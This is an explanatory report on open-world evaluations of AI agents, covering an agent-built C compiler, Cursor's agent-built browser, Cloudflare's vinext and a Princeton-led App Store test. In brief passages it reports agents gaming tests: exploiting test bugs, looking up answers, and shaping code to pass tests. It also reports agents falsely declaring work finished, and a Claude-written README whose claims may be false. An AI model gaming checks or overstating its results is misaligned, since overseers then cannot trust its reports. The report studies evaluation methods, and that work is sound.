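# Open-world evaluations of AI agents: who has run them, what they found and what they cost

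## What open-world evaluations are and why people run them

An open-world evaluation tests an AI agent on one or a few long, realistic tasks, and people judge the agent mainly by closely reading its work and the record of its actions. The task may be to build a web browser, run a shop at a profit or write a research paper, often with real customers and websites. Most AI measurement instead relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that usually come with automatic grading and give every system a comparable score. The term comes from *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed ten such tests from between February 2025 and March 2026.

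Early in 2026, for example, they ran a test of their own in which they told an agent to write a simple iPhone app and get it through Apple's review into the App Store. An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps by using tools, in this case a command line and a browser. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It ran in a scaffold called OpenClaw. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions and a loop to act in. The team set OpenClaw to wake the agent every five minutes to check for news from Apple. The whole attempt, from the first instruction to the published app, was one run. It produced a log, which is a record of the agent's actions, the output of its tools and its written reasoning. Developers charge for a model's use by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one, and writing and submitting the app took about $25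 worth of tokens. The agent had a virtual Mac to itself, but it dealt with Apple's actual reviewers. If the team had built an imitation App Store instead, the agent would have worked in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that keeps it away from real users and services.

A result always depends on both the model and the scaffold. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, November 2026) presented a benchmark of everyday chores modelled on real, anonymised AI use. Changing only the scaffold could move the same model's score by nearly 10 percentage points, according to *日常生活成AI最大考驗？* (張, 2026).

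### Five levels, five dimensions

Kapoor and colleagues place open-world evaluations at the far end of a series of evaluation methods. Each method takes more labour than the last and becomes worthwhile once models do too well on the simpler ones. The examples and weaknesses below come mostly from the essay version, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, April 2026).

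| Level | Examples | What evaluators learn | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question and answer | MMLU, GPQA | Breadth of knowledge | Often multiple choice, which is rarely how people use a model |
| Open-ended chat | WildBench, Arena-Hard-Auto | Quality of free-form answers | One exchange, or a few short ones |
| Agent benchmark, outcome only | SWE-bench (repairs to real software), WebArena (tasks on websites) | Whether the agent completed the task | Nothing on how it did so |
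| Agent benchmark with log analysis | Time-horizon tests by the evaluator METR | How agents succeed, fail or cheat | Predefined tasks in a sandbox |
| Open-world evaluation | An agent-built C compiler, an agent-run shop | The best an agent can do where nobody can define success neatly | Hard to repeat, hard to compare |

The upper levels have since moved closer together. In a present-day agent benchmark each task may contain a whole software project, and the scaffold takes the model through tens or hundreds of tool calls, as Rogge (2026) describes in *Evaluating agents on the Hub*. Length alone therefore no longer marks off an open-world evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues use five dimensions instead:

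- Openness: does the agent deal with live users, services or platforms, or does it stay in a sandbox?
- Complexity and duration: would the task take a person days or weeks, over many steps that depend on each other, or only minutes or hours?
- Number of tasks: are there few enough for someone to inspect each closely?
- Human intervention: may people help after the run has started, when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test?
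- Method of evaluation: does the verdict rest on a close reading of logs or on an average score?

Kapoor and colleagues classify an evaluation as open-world by its overall pattern rather than by any single criterion. For example, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. The agents worked inside a sandbox, so the experiment fails the openness criterion. Kapoor and colleagues still count it because it was a single task that ran for about two weeks and was judged qualitatively. They count Claude Plays Pokémon, a livestream in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet played a video game, for the same reasons. They apply the human intervention criterion rather loosely to both projects. They say in their text that both meet it, but in their survey table people only monitored the compiler project and only set up the Pokémon run.

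A live setting is neither necessary nor sufficient for an open-world evaluation. In Anthropic's search for security flaws in Firefox, agents examined a browser that people use, and the work led to real fixes. But its main purpose was to fix the browser, not to measure what the agents could do. Kapoor and colleagues would accept such a project only if its makers systematically and publicly document which parts the agents did, which parts human experts did, and what came of it, and the Firefox work is not among their ten.

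How a task is graded can also affect whether it counts as an open-world evaluation. OpenAI's GDPval, a collection of office tasks, looks much like one when experts judge the output and like an ordinary benchmark when a language model does.

### Why a benchmark score can be too high

The argument for open-world evaluations starts from construct validity, the degree to which an evaluation captures the ability, or construct, that it is supposed to measure. For example, a score for fixing bugs in a sandbox is a proxy for an agent's ability to ship software, and it can overstate or understate that ability.

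A benchmark can overstate a model's ability partly because automatic grading requires an exact definition of success, and a developer can train a model on the same definition. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, so a precisely graded task is nearly ready-made training material. Harbor, a leading platform for running agent evaluations, is also a platform for such training. Keeping the test tasks secret helps only in part, since they may closely resemble the ones the model practised on. A score can even rise while the model becomes less useful. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of always guessing, which raises a model's score on multiple-choice medical questions but makes it a worse aid to clinical decisions.

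Test items also leak into training data, word for word or in close paraphrase, and some agents have looked up answers online during a test or exploited bugs in it. Benchmarks leave out complications such as vague requests and unexpected replies. Kapoor and colleagues cite work at METR on SWE-bench, which found that the software's maintainers would have refused to merge many of the solutions that passed the automatic tests.

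Benchmark makers have addressed some of these problems. According to Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, the benchmark Agents' Last Exam publishes new tasks about every six months and calculates its official ranking from private ones. This limits leaks but doesn't stop developers from training on tasks of the same type. ShellBench includes the kind of disorder found in real work. A typical task pairs a request of about 43 words with a workspace of 188 files, including outdated records, near-identical account names and sometimes malicious instructions. The best model in November 2026, GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.5% of the tasks, so a benchmark can include considerable disorder and still be hard for the strongest public models. However, the disorder is simulated. The e-mails and web pages are stored files, and no real customers or reviewers are involved.

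### Why it can be too low

An agent that can do a job may fail the benchmark version of it for a trivial reason, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to block programs), a limit on requests or a button that does not respond. The frequency of CAPTCHAs affects scores on web benchmarks. A person can solve the puzzle during a single task and let the agent continue, but nobody has time to do this for hundreds of tasks, each repeated for every new model.

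Cost also leads benchmark designers to keep tasks small and budgets low. Carlini's compiler cost about $20,000 in model use, so a benchmark of a hundred such tasks would cost $2 million for each model, with a single attempt at each task. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, makes a related complaint in No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026) that the standard grid of scores at a model's release doesn't account for how long the model is allowed to think.

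Benchmarks also report averages, which are the wrong measure for some purposes. Kapoor and colleagues want to find the best an agent can do with an ample budget and with incidental obstacles removed, which they call upper-bound elicitation. They argue that what works today at great expense and with a helper available may soon be cheap and common, and that a demonstration gives companies, institutions and lawmakers time to prepare. A demonstration shows only that something is possible, so forecasting how soon it will become common requires other evidence.

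This half of the case is harder for benchmark makers to answer. They can rotate tasks and add clutter, but the cost of running long tasks still grows with the number of tasks. When a stronger model finds a loophole in a benchmark, the makers have to release a new version and retest older models, which can take months and disrupts comparisons over time. The team behind an open-world evaluation can do a dry run, fix what goes wrong, and intervene during the actual run.

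Logs contain information that a final score doesn't. Long runs now produce millions of tokens, and sometimes billions. *Transect* (2026) lists what evaluators lose when they reduce such a run to one number: abandoned strategies, recoveries from error, unexpected behaviour and attempts to game the test.

### What benchmarks do better

The statistician David Donoho called benchmarking the "secret sauce" behind the success of machine learning over half a century. A benchmark gives researchers the same target, so they can work separately and check whether each other's methods are an improvement. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), who ran an open-world evaluation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, grant that automatic checking makes a test "objective, repeatable, and cheap to scale".

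Benchmarks with many runs can detect small differences between agents. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) describes ShellBench, which covered 12 models in five scaffolds and 53,100 graded runs. GPT-6.1 Sol came within about one percentage point of GPT-6 Astra, at 17 cents a run against $1.01. Open-world evaluations could not support such a comparison because they have only one run or a handful, and chance differences between runs may be larger than the difference between two agents. Repeated runs also measure reliability, which a single published app cannot show. ThinkingBox, a Microsoft benchmark presented in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026), tests whether an agent can complete a task twenty times in a row.

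Open-world evaluations have other weaknesses, most of which follow from their strengths. Experts have to spend a lot of time judging the work. A log can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so even careful readers miss things. Each time a person helps the agent, it becomes less clear how much of the success is due to the agent. The internet also keeps changing, so an agent given the same task a year later may find a finished solution online, which would make the task a different test.

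Few people in this debate want to abolish benchmarks. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls only one kind obsolete, the text-only test that is easy to grade, takes hours at most and on which human experts still outperform AI. It recommends dropping at least one of those features, and open-world evaluations drop two, easy grading and short tasks. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* says that people who dwell on the flaws of benchmarks should imagine having none. The Princeton University group behind much of the open-world work evidently still values benchmarks too, since it maintains a standardised ranking of agents and a benchmark of 270 tasks drawn from 90 scientific papers, both listed on its page, *SAgE*.

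### Who runs them, and how the designs differ

AI developers, software companies, universities, non-profit groups and individual programmers began running open-world evaluations at about the same time. In Princeton University's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026), Arvind Narayanan, one of the Princeton researchers, takes this as a sign of "pent-up demand for new approaches to AI evaluation". Developers also have their own reason to run them. Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Mythos Preview "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations", meaning that its scores were too close to the maximum for the company to learn much from them.

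Kapoor and colleagues surveyed these scattered efforts to find out what they had in common, and they call the survey incomplete. Two of the ten projects have ties to the survey's co-authors: one is the work of Dimitris Papailiopoulos, and another belongs to AI Digest, Shoshannah Tekofsky's organisation. They found that almost every published evaluation lacked at least one of four things: a clear statement of what it was meant to measure, a record of human interventions, public logs, or an account of cost alongside capability. In many cases the only report came from the people who had run the experiment.

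CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) is their attempt to run better evaluations. It began in April 2026 with 17 researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry, with differing expectations about the future of AI. Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Princeton AI Lab fund it. The group planned to run a new evaluation every one or two months. The first was the app evaluation, and the second, on AI research, came only in the summer.

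Sorted by what the agent has to produce and who decides whether it succeeded, the evaluations fall into seven groups, which come below in this order:

- Software that agents build and the experimenters themselves report on. Four of the ten belong here: Carlini's compiler, a web browser from the company Cursor, a design tool from OpenAI, and a rewrite of the web framework Next.js at Cloudflare.
- The CRUX app, where the decision lay with Apple.
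- Shops with real customers and money, beginning with Project Vend, in which Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had a Claude agent run a small store in Anthropic's office.
- Agents that the public can watch for weeks or months, as in Claude Plays Pokémon and AI Digest's AI Village, where several agents share a group chat and pursue goals such as raising money for charity.
- Office work. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave agents three tasks from his own job, and GDPval and similar collections put the same question to larger samples of work.
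- Research with a measurable target, such as Andrej Karpathy's automated tuning of a small language model, or the attempt by Papailiopoulos and collaborators to have agents train a neural network to act as a general-purpose computer.
- Research papers that experts grade, which is the design of the second CRUX evaluation.

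## Software built by agents and reported by its makers

The makers' reports on the four software projects would be weak evidence by themselves. But Anthropic and Cursor published the code their agents wrote, and within days people outside the companies were compiling it, testing it and complaining about it. Much of what is known about the quality of the compiler and the browser comes from them.

### How sixteen agents wrote a C compiler

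Carlini wanted a C compiler, written from scratch in Rust, that could compile the Linux kernel. He had been giving this task to the whole Claude 4 series of models. The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. In February 2026 he tried again with Opus 4.6.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a simple scaffold. Coding agents normally stop after a while and wait for a person to answer a question or give the next instruction, so Carlini ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an endless loop that started a new session with the same prompt whenever one ended. The prompt described the problem and told the agent to break it into small pieces, track its progress, and keep choosing the next piece until the result was perfect. One agent accidentally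 ended its own loop by shutting down the program that ran it. Sixteen agents worked at once and ran nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks.

They shared the work through git, the standard tool for recording changes to code and merging them:

1. An agent claimed a task by putting a small text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git blocked the second claim and that agent had to pick something else.
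2. The agent worked on its own copy of the code, merged in the other agents' changes, sent its own changes to the shared copy and deleted the claim.
3. The loop started a fresh session in a new container, an isolated environment with no trace of the last session.

No agent was in charge, and the agents had no other way to communicate. Each usually worked on what seemed the most obvious next problem. Their changes often conflicted, but they resolved the conflicts. Each new session had no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed README files and progress notes. An agent stuck on a bug would often keep a running list of failed fixes.

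Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests. The agents worked towards whatever the tests rewarded, so a faulty test would have led them to solve the wrong problem. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that tried to build open-source programs, and added tests for the mistakes he saw. He also had to adapt the tests to the model. They printed only a few lines, because a model can work with only a limited amount of text at once and long output fills it up. Claude can't tell how much time has passed and would run tests for hours, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell when it had broken something. Different agents got different samples, so together they still covered everything.

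A rough calculation by a veteran compiler writer, in Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), shows why good tests matter so much here. It assumes that a model gets each file right 90% of the time. The compiler has 351 files, so the chance of getting them all right in one attempt is practically zero. A part with eleven files would come out right about 31% of the time (the post has 3.1%, evidently a slip), and thirteen attempts at it would give a 99% chance of at least one correct version. Tests would still be needed to identify which version is correct.

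This arrangement stopped working with the Linux kernel. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could take a different one. Once the pass rate reached 99%, each agent took a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite. But the kernel is a single program, so all sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got around this with GCC, the long-established free C compiler. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files compiled with Claude's compiler. If it failed, the test could switch some of those files to GCC and try again, which narrowed the search. Different agents could then work on different bugs in different files. Even after that, some pairs of files worked separately but failed together,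 and finding them took another round of searching.

The survey describes the human role here as "monitoring", which seems too weak. Nobody debugged alongside the agents, but Carlini supplied the goal, some of the design, the test suites and a reference compiler, GCC, to check results against. He gave some agents special jobs, such as merging duplicate code or criticising the design from the viewpoint of an experienced Rust programmer. Late in the project, when new features kept breaking old ones, he built a checking system that made it harder for agents to submit changes that broke existing code.

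### What the compiler could do, and where it got stuck

The agents had no internet access, and the finished compiler uses no outside code except Rust's standard library. Carlini reports that it passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests. It built a version of Linux 6.9 that starts up on three processor families. It also compiled the databases PostgreSQL and Redis, the video software FFmpeg, the machine emulator QEMU and the game Doom.

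Carlini also reports what didn't work. On ordinary PC processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage has to fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for this step, which Carlini describes as cheating. The assembler and linker, the two tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so his demonstration video used GCC's instead. Even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produced less efficient code than GCC did with all optimisations off.

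Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but was only partly successful, because new features and bug fixes frequently broke things that had worked before. Kapoor and colleagues describe this in their survey table as a ceiling at around 100,000 lines of code, but Carlini gives that figure as the size of the finished compiler. He places the frequent breakages near the end of the project and thinks the compiler had "nearly reached the limits of Opus's abilities", but his account doesn't show that size was the cause. He was using Opus 4.6 in a bare-bones scaffold, so the result is weak evidence about later models.

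The agents kept working on the compiler after Carlini's post. The README published with Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler* reports that the compiler has its own working assembler and linker, passes all 237 of PostgreSQL's regression tests and builds more than 150 additional projects. It also describes the compiler as a drop-in replacement for GCC, though Carlini had written in the post that it was not one yet. These claims deserve some caution because Claude wrote all but one paragraph of the README. The human who wrote that paragraph says "I do not recommend you use this code!" and warns that the documentation may contain false claims and that nobody has validated the code for correctness.

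### "Hello world does not compile"

Within hours of the release, a user reported that the compiler failed on the example in its README, a program that prints a one-line greeting. The report, the project's issue number 1, drew 288 thumbs-up reactions and more than 200 comments, according to harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026). Some commenters tagged Claude and asked it to fix the bug, while others wrote that their jobs were safe.

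The cause was that Claude's compiler could not find a few standard header files, which even a simple C program uses and which come with a compiler rather than with the operating system. It looked for GCC's copies in a fixed list of folders for GCC versions 10 to 14, but recent versions of Fedora and Ubuntu come with GCC 15 or later. figitaki (2026) diagnosed this in *Fix #1* and proposed adding the missing folders. Other users pointed out that the new list would still fail on some systems and that using a fixed list was a poor idea. The proposal was still pending in April 2026, with no visible reply from Anthropic.

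The bug hardly matters as a measure of the agents' ability to write a compiler, but it does expose a limit of the tests. The agents could compile a kernel on the machine they were working on, but apparently the tests didn't check whether the compiler would run on a newly installed one. The bug also qualifies the README's claim that the compiler needs no external toolchain, because on an affected system it couldn't compile a "Hello, world" program without files from the right version of GCC.

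### Outsiders test the compiler

The test on harshanu.space, published on February 8, compared Claude's compiler with GCC on two identical virtual machines. Claude's compiler compiled all 2,844 C files of the Linux kernel without an error. Linking them into one program then failed with about 40,784 errors, because the compiler had produced faulty cross-references for some of the kernel's data. This doesn't necessarily contradict Carlini, whose demonstration used GCC's assembler and linker. This build used GCC only for the 16-bit code and the files already written in assembly language, so the fault may lie in the compiler's own assembler.

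SQLite compiled, answered every query correctly and passed five tests meant to crash it. But a set of database operations took two hours and six minutes, compared with 10.3 seconds when SQLite was compiled with GCC without optimisation. The compiler produced identical files with its optimisation settings on and off.

A single query took nearly all of the two hours, running about 158,000 times slower than with GCC. According to harshanu.space, each step takes roughly four times as long because the compiler keeps moving values in and out of memory, the larger program adds another factor of two or three, and the slowdown compounds over a billion steps. It can't compound that way, because if every step takes twelve times as long, so does the whole query. Something else must have gone wrong, perhaps a bug that made SQLite use a much slower search method but still return the right answer.

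John Regehr, whose research group makes tools for finding compiler bugs, ran the most informative test. Two of the tools, Csmith and YARPGen, write random C programs to catch miscompilations, where the compiler gives no warning but the finished program does the wrong thing. A GitHub user had already found that Claude's compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr (2026) ran YARPGen in a loop on a copy of the compiler. Whenever the compiler miscompiled a program, he used another tool to shrink the program to a few lines, then gave it to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and told it to fix the bug and add a test for it.

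After eleven fixes, an overnight run of around 200,000 YARPGen programs found no more miscompilations. Regehr then switched to Csmith, which he had not used to find any of the eleven, and another 200,000 or so programs found none either. Many of the bugs involved C's conversions between signed and unsigned numbers. For example, minus eight converted to an unsigned 32-bit number should become 4,294,967,288, but the compiler could still treat it as minus eight. Regehr thinks these are the mistakes of someone who writes a C compiler without reading the language standard closely, and he doesn't recall finding one like them in GCC. He writes that for people who work on production compilers, this compiler "isn't even a useful prototype", but he also thinks many programmers could not have produced one this capable in six months.

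Regehr's result suggests that the agents had not tailored the compiler to its tests all the way through. If they had, he argues, eleven small repairs should not have been enough to get it through hundreds of thousands of random programs. He had thought it quite possible that the design would turn out to be incapable of handling C in general. Two weeks earlier, Lattner (2026) had argued in *The Claude C Compiler* that several design choices looked like attempts to pass tests rather than to solve the general problem, and that the compiler would not generalise well beyond its test suite. Chris Lattner's view carries weight because he built Clang, one of the main production compilers.

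Lattner's case is stronger for programs that contain errors. A C compiler has to reject certain mistakes, and the reviewer at Shape of Code found that Claude's often doesn't. For instance, it accepts arithmetic on whole data structures and contradictory declarations of the same name. He suspects the training data is the cause, since most published code compiles and so contains few such mistakes. The test set-up may also have contributed. Building SQLite or the Linux kernel tests a compiler only on code that is supposed to be valid, and so does Regehr's method. The reviewer also found that a section of agent-written code for a common optimisation, avoiding repeated calculations, had no effect on the programs he compiled, which evidently no test had detected.

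Critics also disputed how far the agents had worked from scratch. Carlini calls the project a "clean-room implementation" because the agents had no internet access, but the model had been trained on a great deal of compiler code. Lattner thinks Claude in effect translated large parts of GCC and of LLVM, the compiler framework underneath Clang, into Rust. He doesn't object to this, since he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang, but he sees nothing new in the design and compares the result to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. Shape of Code reports that searches for a selection of the source comments found no matches in existing compilers. Lattner could still be right, because a translation can preserve the design of the original code while changing the wording.

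### Cursor's browser and the agents that would not share

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, published its browser experiment in January 2026, a few weeks before the compiler came out. Agents running mostly on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 built the browser, called FastRender. Wilson Lin, the engineer in charge, had started it as a personal project the previous November. He chose a browser because building one is a huge task with detailed public specifications, and because anyone can see from a rendered page how well the browser works.

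Carlini's agents had equal roles and recorded their claims on tasks in a folder, which worked well enough. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reports that a similar system failed. Agents held their claims too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three because the rest were waiting. Lin then let agents read the shared file freely and rejected a change only if another agent had altered the file in the meantime. This was more robust, but because no agent was responsible for the whole project, agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, and the project made little progress.

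It took several more attempts to find a structure that worked. The sequence below comes mainly from a follow-up, Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*.

| Design | What went wrong |
| --- | --- |
| One agent (Claude Opus 4.5) with a written plan, which Lin repeatedly told to keep going | It lost track and kept stopping to announce success |
| Several agents on separate parts of the plan, started by hand | They could not communicate or give feedback on the project as a whole |
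| Equal agents with a shared file | Waiting, confusion over claims, nobody took on hard problems |
| A planner, a lead agent, workers, and a judge that decided whether to go another round | Everything waited for the slowest worker, and the plan could not change midway |
| A lead agent that also did the planning, and workers | The lead had too many jobs: it paused at random, did the work itself and declared the project finished too early |
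| A main planner, sub-planners for parts of the project, and workers | The final design, with no major changes needed since |

In the final design, the main planner studies the current state of the project and sets tasks, but writes no code. It can hand a whole area to a sub-planner, which can divide that area again. Each worker gets one task and its own copy of the code, but no information about the rest of the system. When it finishes, it sends the planner a report of what it did and any concerns or surprises. Lin also tried an "integrator" agent that checked all the work before it was added to the project, but he removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

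A flat team of agents worked for Carlini and failed for Lin, but neither ran the comparison that would show why. Carlini's agents claimed tasks in separate files and used git to resolve conflicting claims, while Lin's all had to update the same file. Carlini also had hundreds of ready-made failing tests for the compiler, which divided the work without a planner. His agents did get in each other's way on the kernel, where the work was not divided like this, and he fixed the problem by writing a better test. The models also differed. Lin found GPT-5.2 much better at long independent work than Opus 4.5, which tended to stop early and take shortcuts, and better at planning than GPT-5.1-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically for coding.

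The main run lasted about a week. Lin's posts mention hundreds of agents, but in an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), he put the peak at about 2,000, with around 300 on each of several large machines. The agents could consult copies of the web standards, catch errors with Rust's strict compiler, and compare screenshots of their rendered pages with the correct appearance. Lin said that people could stop the system during a run but not steer it. They influenced it between runs by rewriting the instructions. Lin blames his own initial specification, for example, for the first version's architecture, which could not grow into a full browser.

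### Did the browser ever build?

Lin's first post linked to more than a million lines of Rust and showed a video of the browser, but included no instructions for running it. Two days later, the blogger embedding-shapes (2026) tried to run it and reported, in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors, that Cursor's automatic checks were failing, and that none of the last 100 commits (recorded sets of changes) compiled cleanly. The blogger concluded that the browser had seemingly never compiled.

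Cursor replied on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that the system sometimes left the code temporarily incomplete, and that a newer version fixed the problems. In the interview, Lin described the errors as deliberate. When he had insisted that every commit be perfect, one small mistake could halt all work because many agents would try to fix it. So he let agents submit code with minor errors and relied on others to repair them soon afterwards. He says the number of errors stayed small and steady.

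That explanation fits the evidence better than the claim that the browser never built. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, and at that rate the last 100 commits cover six minutes. But embedding-shapes was right about the published evidence, because anyone who downloaded the code that week had no working version and no way to check the video. Cursor announced its result without a separate, clean copy of the code. Lin has since written that a system like this needs one, which an agent tidies up before each release.

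The updated version worked. When the programmer Willison followed the new instructions on January 19, it opened a browser window (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). It displayed his own site and Google's home page mostly correctly, though Google's page had unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. In the demonstration a few days later, GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN were usable but slow. One of the agents had disabled JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because the part of the browser that runs it wasn't finished.

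Commenters on Hacker News also disputed the words "from scratch", saying the agents had glued together Servo, an existing open-source browser engine, and other people's components. Willison thought the obvious rendering faults showed that the agents were not simply wrapping an existing engine. The agents wrote much of the engine themselves, but they used Taffy, an outside library, for two important kinds of page layout, and an existing JavaScript engine as a stopgap while other agents were still writing a new one. Lin said that he had never specified which parts the agents had to write themselves, and a later run included a list of forbidden libraries.

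The most effective criticism of FastRender was another browser. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that the blogger behind embedding-shapes spent three days directing a single Codex agent to build a browser that could display web pages. It had 20,000 lines of Rust and used no outside Rust libraries, while FastRender had around 1.6 million lines by then. The comparison suggests that the number of lines, which featured heavily in the publicity for FastRender, is a poor measure of achievement. It isn't a fair test of one agent against thousands, because a person guided the small browser throughout and the two may differ in how much of the web they can handle.

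Lin says the browser was only an exercise to test how agents work together. Fortune (2026) asked whether agents could work for days on a big project without drifting off the task, and answered "mostly yes". Many readers instead took the experiment as a claim about a browser. Kapoor and colleagues see the same confusion over Carlini's compiler, so their first recommendation is that evaluators state exactly which ability a test is meant to measure.

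### A design tool that only its maker has described

OpenAI's entry in the survey is much weaker evidence. In February 2026 Derrick Choi of OpenAI had GPT-5.3 Codex work alone for about 25 hours on a design tool, and it wrote 35,000 lines of code. His report says the agent planned in milestones and checked its work along the way. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the report barely analyses the finished product, and they know of no independent evaluation or live demonstration. It was useful at the time to learn that a model could work coherently for 25 hours, but nobody outside OpenAI has established how good the design tool is.

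### Rebuilding software that already has tests

Shortly before Cursor's announcement, Willison predicted that somebody would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and he called the existing test suites for browsers "the cheat code". If the tests already exist, agents have a precise target and people don't have to do the work that took up most of Carlini's time. This makes rewriting an existing program easier than its size suggests.

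Cloudflare's vinext is the clearest case. In February 2026, a Cloudflare engineer named Faulkner used Claude, in a scaffold called OpenCode, to spend about a week reimplementing Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. Cloudflare reported that vinext covered 94% of the Next.js API, the set of functions and settings that programmers use. It also reported that vinext prepared sites for release 4.4 times faster and produced files that were 57% smaller. The new version runs on Vite, an existing tool for building websites. Vite is no substitute for React, the user-interface library that Next.js is built around, so Kapoor and colleagues must have slipped when they wrote that vinext runs on Vite "rather than React". In their own table, they credit a Vite plug-in for React Server Components with much of the work.

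The 94% coverage figure counts which functions exist, and a function can exist without behaving correctly in every situation. Readers who examined vinext after its release found security limitations and doubted how far the result would carry over to other software. They noted that the project relied heavily on tests that Next.js and Vite already had. Such a project can easily fall short on security, because tests written for the original mostly cover what the software should do for ordinary users, while attackers look for what nobody thought to test. Faulkner also worked with the agent throughout, so vinext is stronger evidence of what an engineer and an agent can do together in a week than of what an agent can do alone.

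MirrorCode, from Epoch AI, evaluates agents by having them reimplement large programs. Kapoor and colleagues count it among the newest open-world evaluations. They also cite it when they recommend reporting progress relative to spending, so that readers can judge whether the agent would have got further with a bigger budget.

### Who would maintain it?

A working program is strong but limited evidence. A kernel that starts up can't be faked, because a great many translated instructions have to be right at the same time. The builds provide much less evidence about speed, security and whether someone can still change the software in two years, which users also care about.

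The only outside measurement of maintainability is of Cursor's browser, FastRender. In *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), Software Improvement Group rated the code 1.3 stars out of 5, which puts it among the least maintainable 5% of the systems the company sees. The architecture scored 2.1 because its parts depend on each other so much that a change in one is likely to disturb another. The company estimates that a change to FastRender would take about four times as long as the same change in a well-built system. Software Improvement Group sells the tool that produced these scores. It calibrated them on code that people maintain, so they don't show whether tangled code slows agents as much as it slows people.

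The company believes it does, and argues that current models struggle with large, tangled codebases. The evidence from the two projects is mixed. In one of Cursor's later runs, agents split the browser into many self-contained parts, which left the code badly broken, but they had it working again within days. GPT-5.3 Codex repaired eleven bugs in a compiler that a different company's model had written, guided only by short failing examples and two reference compilers. Carlini, however, found that Opus 4.6 kept breaking the compiler it had written. He was using a different model and asking for new features as well as repairs, which is harder, so it isn't clear which of these made the difference.

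Regehr never checked whether the eleven fixes were good in any deeper sense. "I don't care to try to understand a vibe coded C compiler", he writes, using the popular term for code that someone has an AI write without reading it. If many people feel that way, software of this kind will depend on agents for its upkeep. Lattner lists who will maintain it among the big open questions. Carlini's earlier job, breaking into software to find its weaknesses, left him with a related worry. When nobody is watching the work, it is easy to see the tests pass and assume the job is done, and he is uneasy about programmers releasing code they have never personally verified.

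So far outsiders have treated the compiler as something to experiment on, making repairs in their own copies. Regehr published his copy and invited others to continue the testing, and in March an automated account called blitzy was adding features and fixes to another. The browser was never meant for use, as Lin has said repeatedly. Cursor did plan to ship a much smaller piece of an agent's work, whose success was easy to measure. A long-running agent made the video rendering in one of the company's upcoming products 25 times faster by rewriting it, and Cursor merged the code. A more ambitious rewrite of the editor's own interface added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000 over three weeks. By January it had passed the automatic checks and was still awaiting human review.

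## Publishing an app through Apple's review

Apple decided whether the first CRUX evaluation had succeeded, whereas in the software projects above the people who ran the experiment decided. Kapoor and colleagues asked for a simple app because they wanted to test whether the agent could do the rest of the work of publishing an app, not whether it could program. A developer has to obtain signing certificates from Apple, prepare a description and screenshots, put a privacy policy on a public web page, answer questionnaires about compliance and deal with reviewers over several days. This work is slow and bureaucratic, and evaluators had studied it much less than coding.

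The team also recorded every human intervention and sorted the interventions by cause.

### What the agent had to work with

The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, had administrator rights on its virtual Mac and could see the screen and control the mouse and keyboard. It also had an Apple Developer account, a GitHub account for storing the code and hosting the privacy policy, and a Gmail account for writing to Apple. The team left OpenClaw mostly as an ordinary user would find it, apart from the instructions, extra permissions, frequent wake-ups and a helper agent that checked the main agent's output. They accepted OpenClaw's known security risks because they wanted to see the most an agent could do.

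The team judged the agent mainly on whether the app was published, and secondarily on how much help it needed. The agent could ask for help whenever it thought it needed to, and the team checked on it once a day in case it had silently stalled. They told the agent that this was an evaluation and that they would judge it on how often it asked for unnecessary help, but that it could freely hand over some tasks, such as CAPTCHAs. They feared that without this explanation it might avoid asking even when it should.

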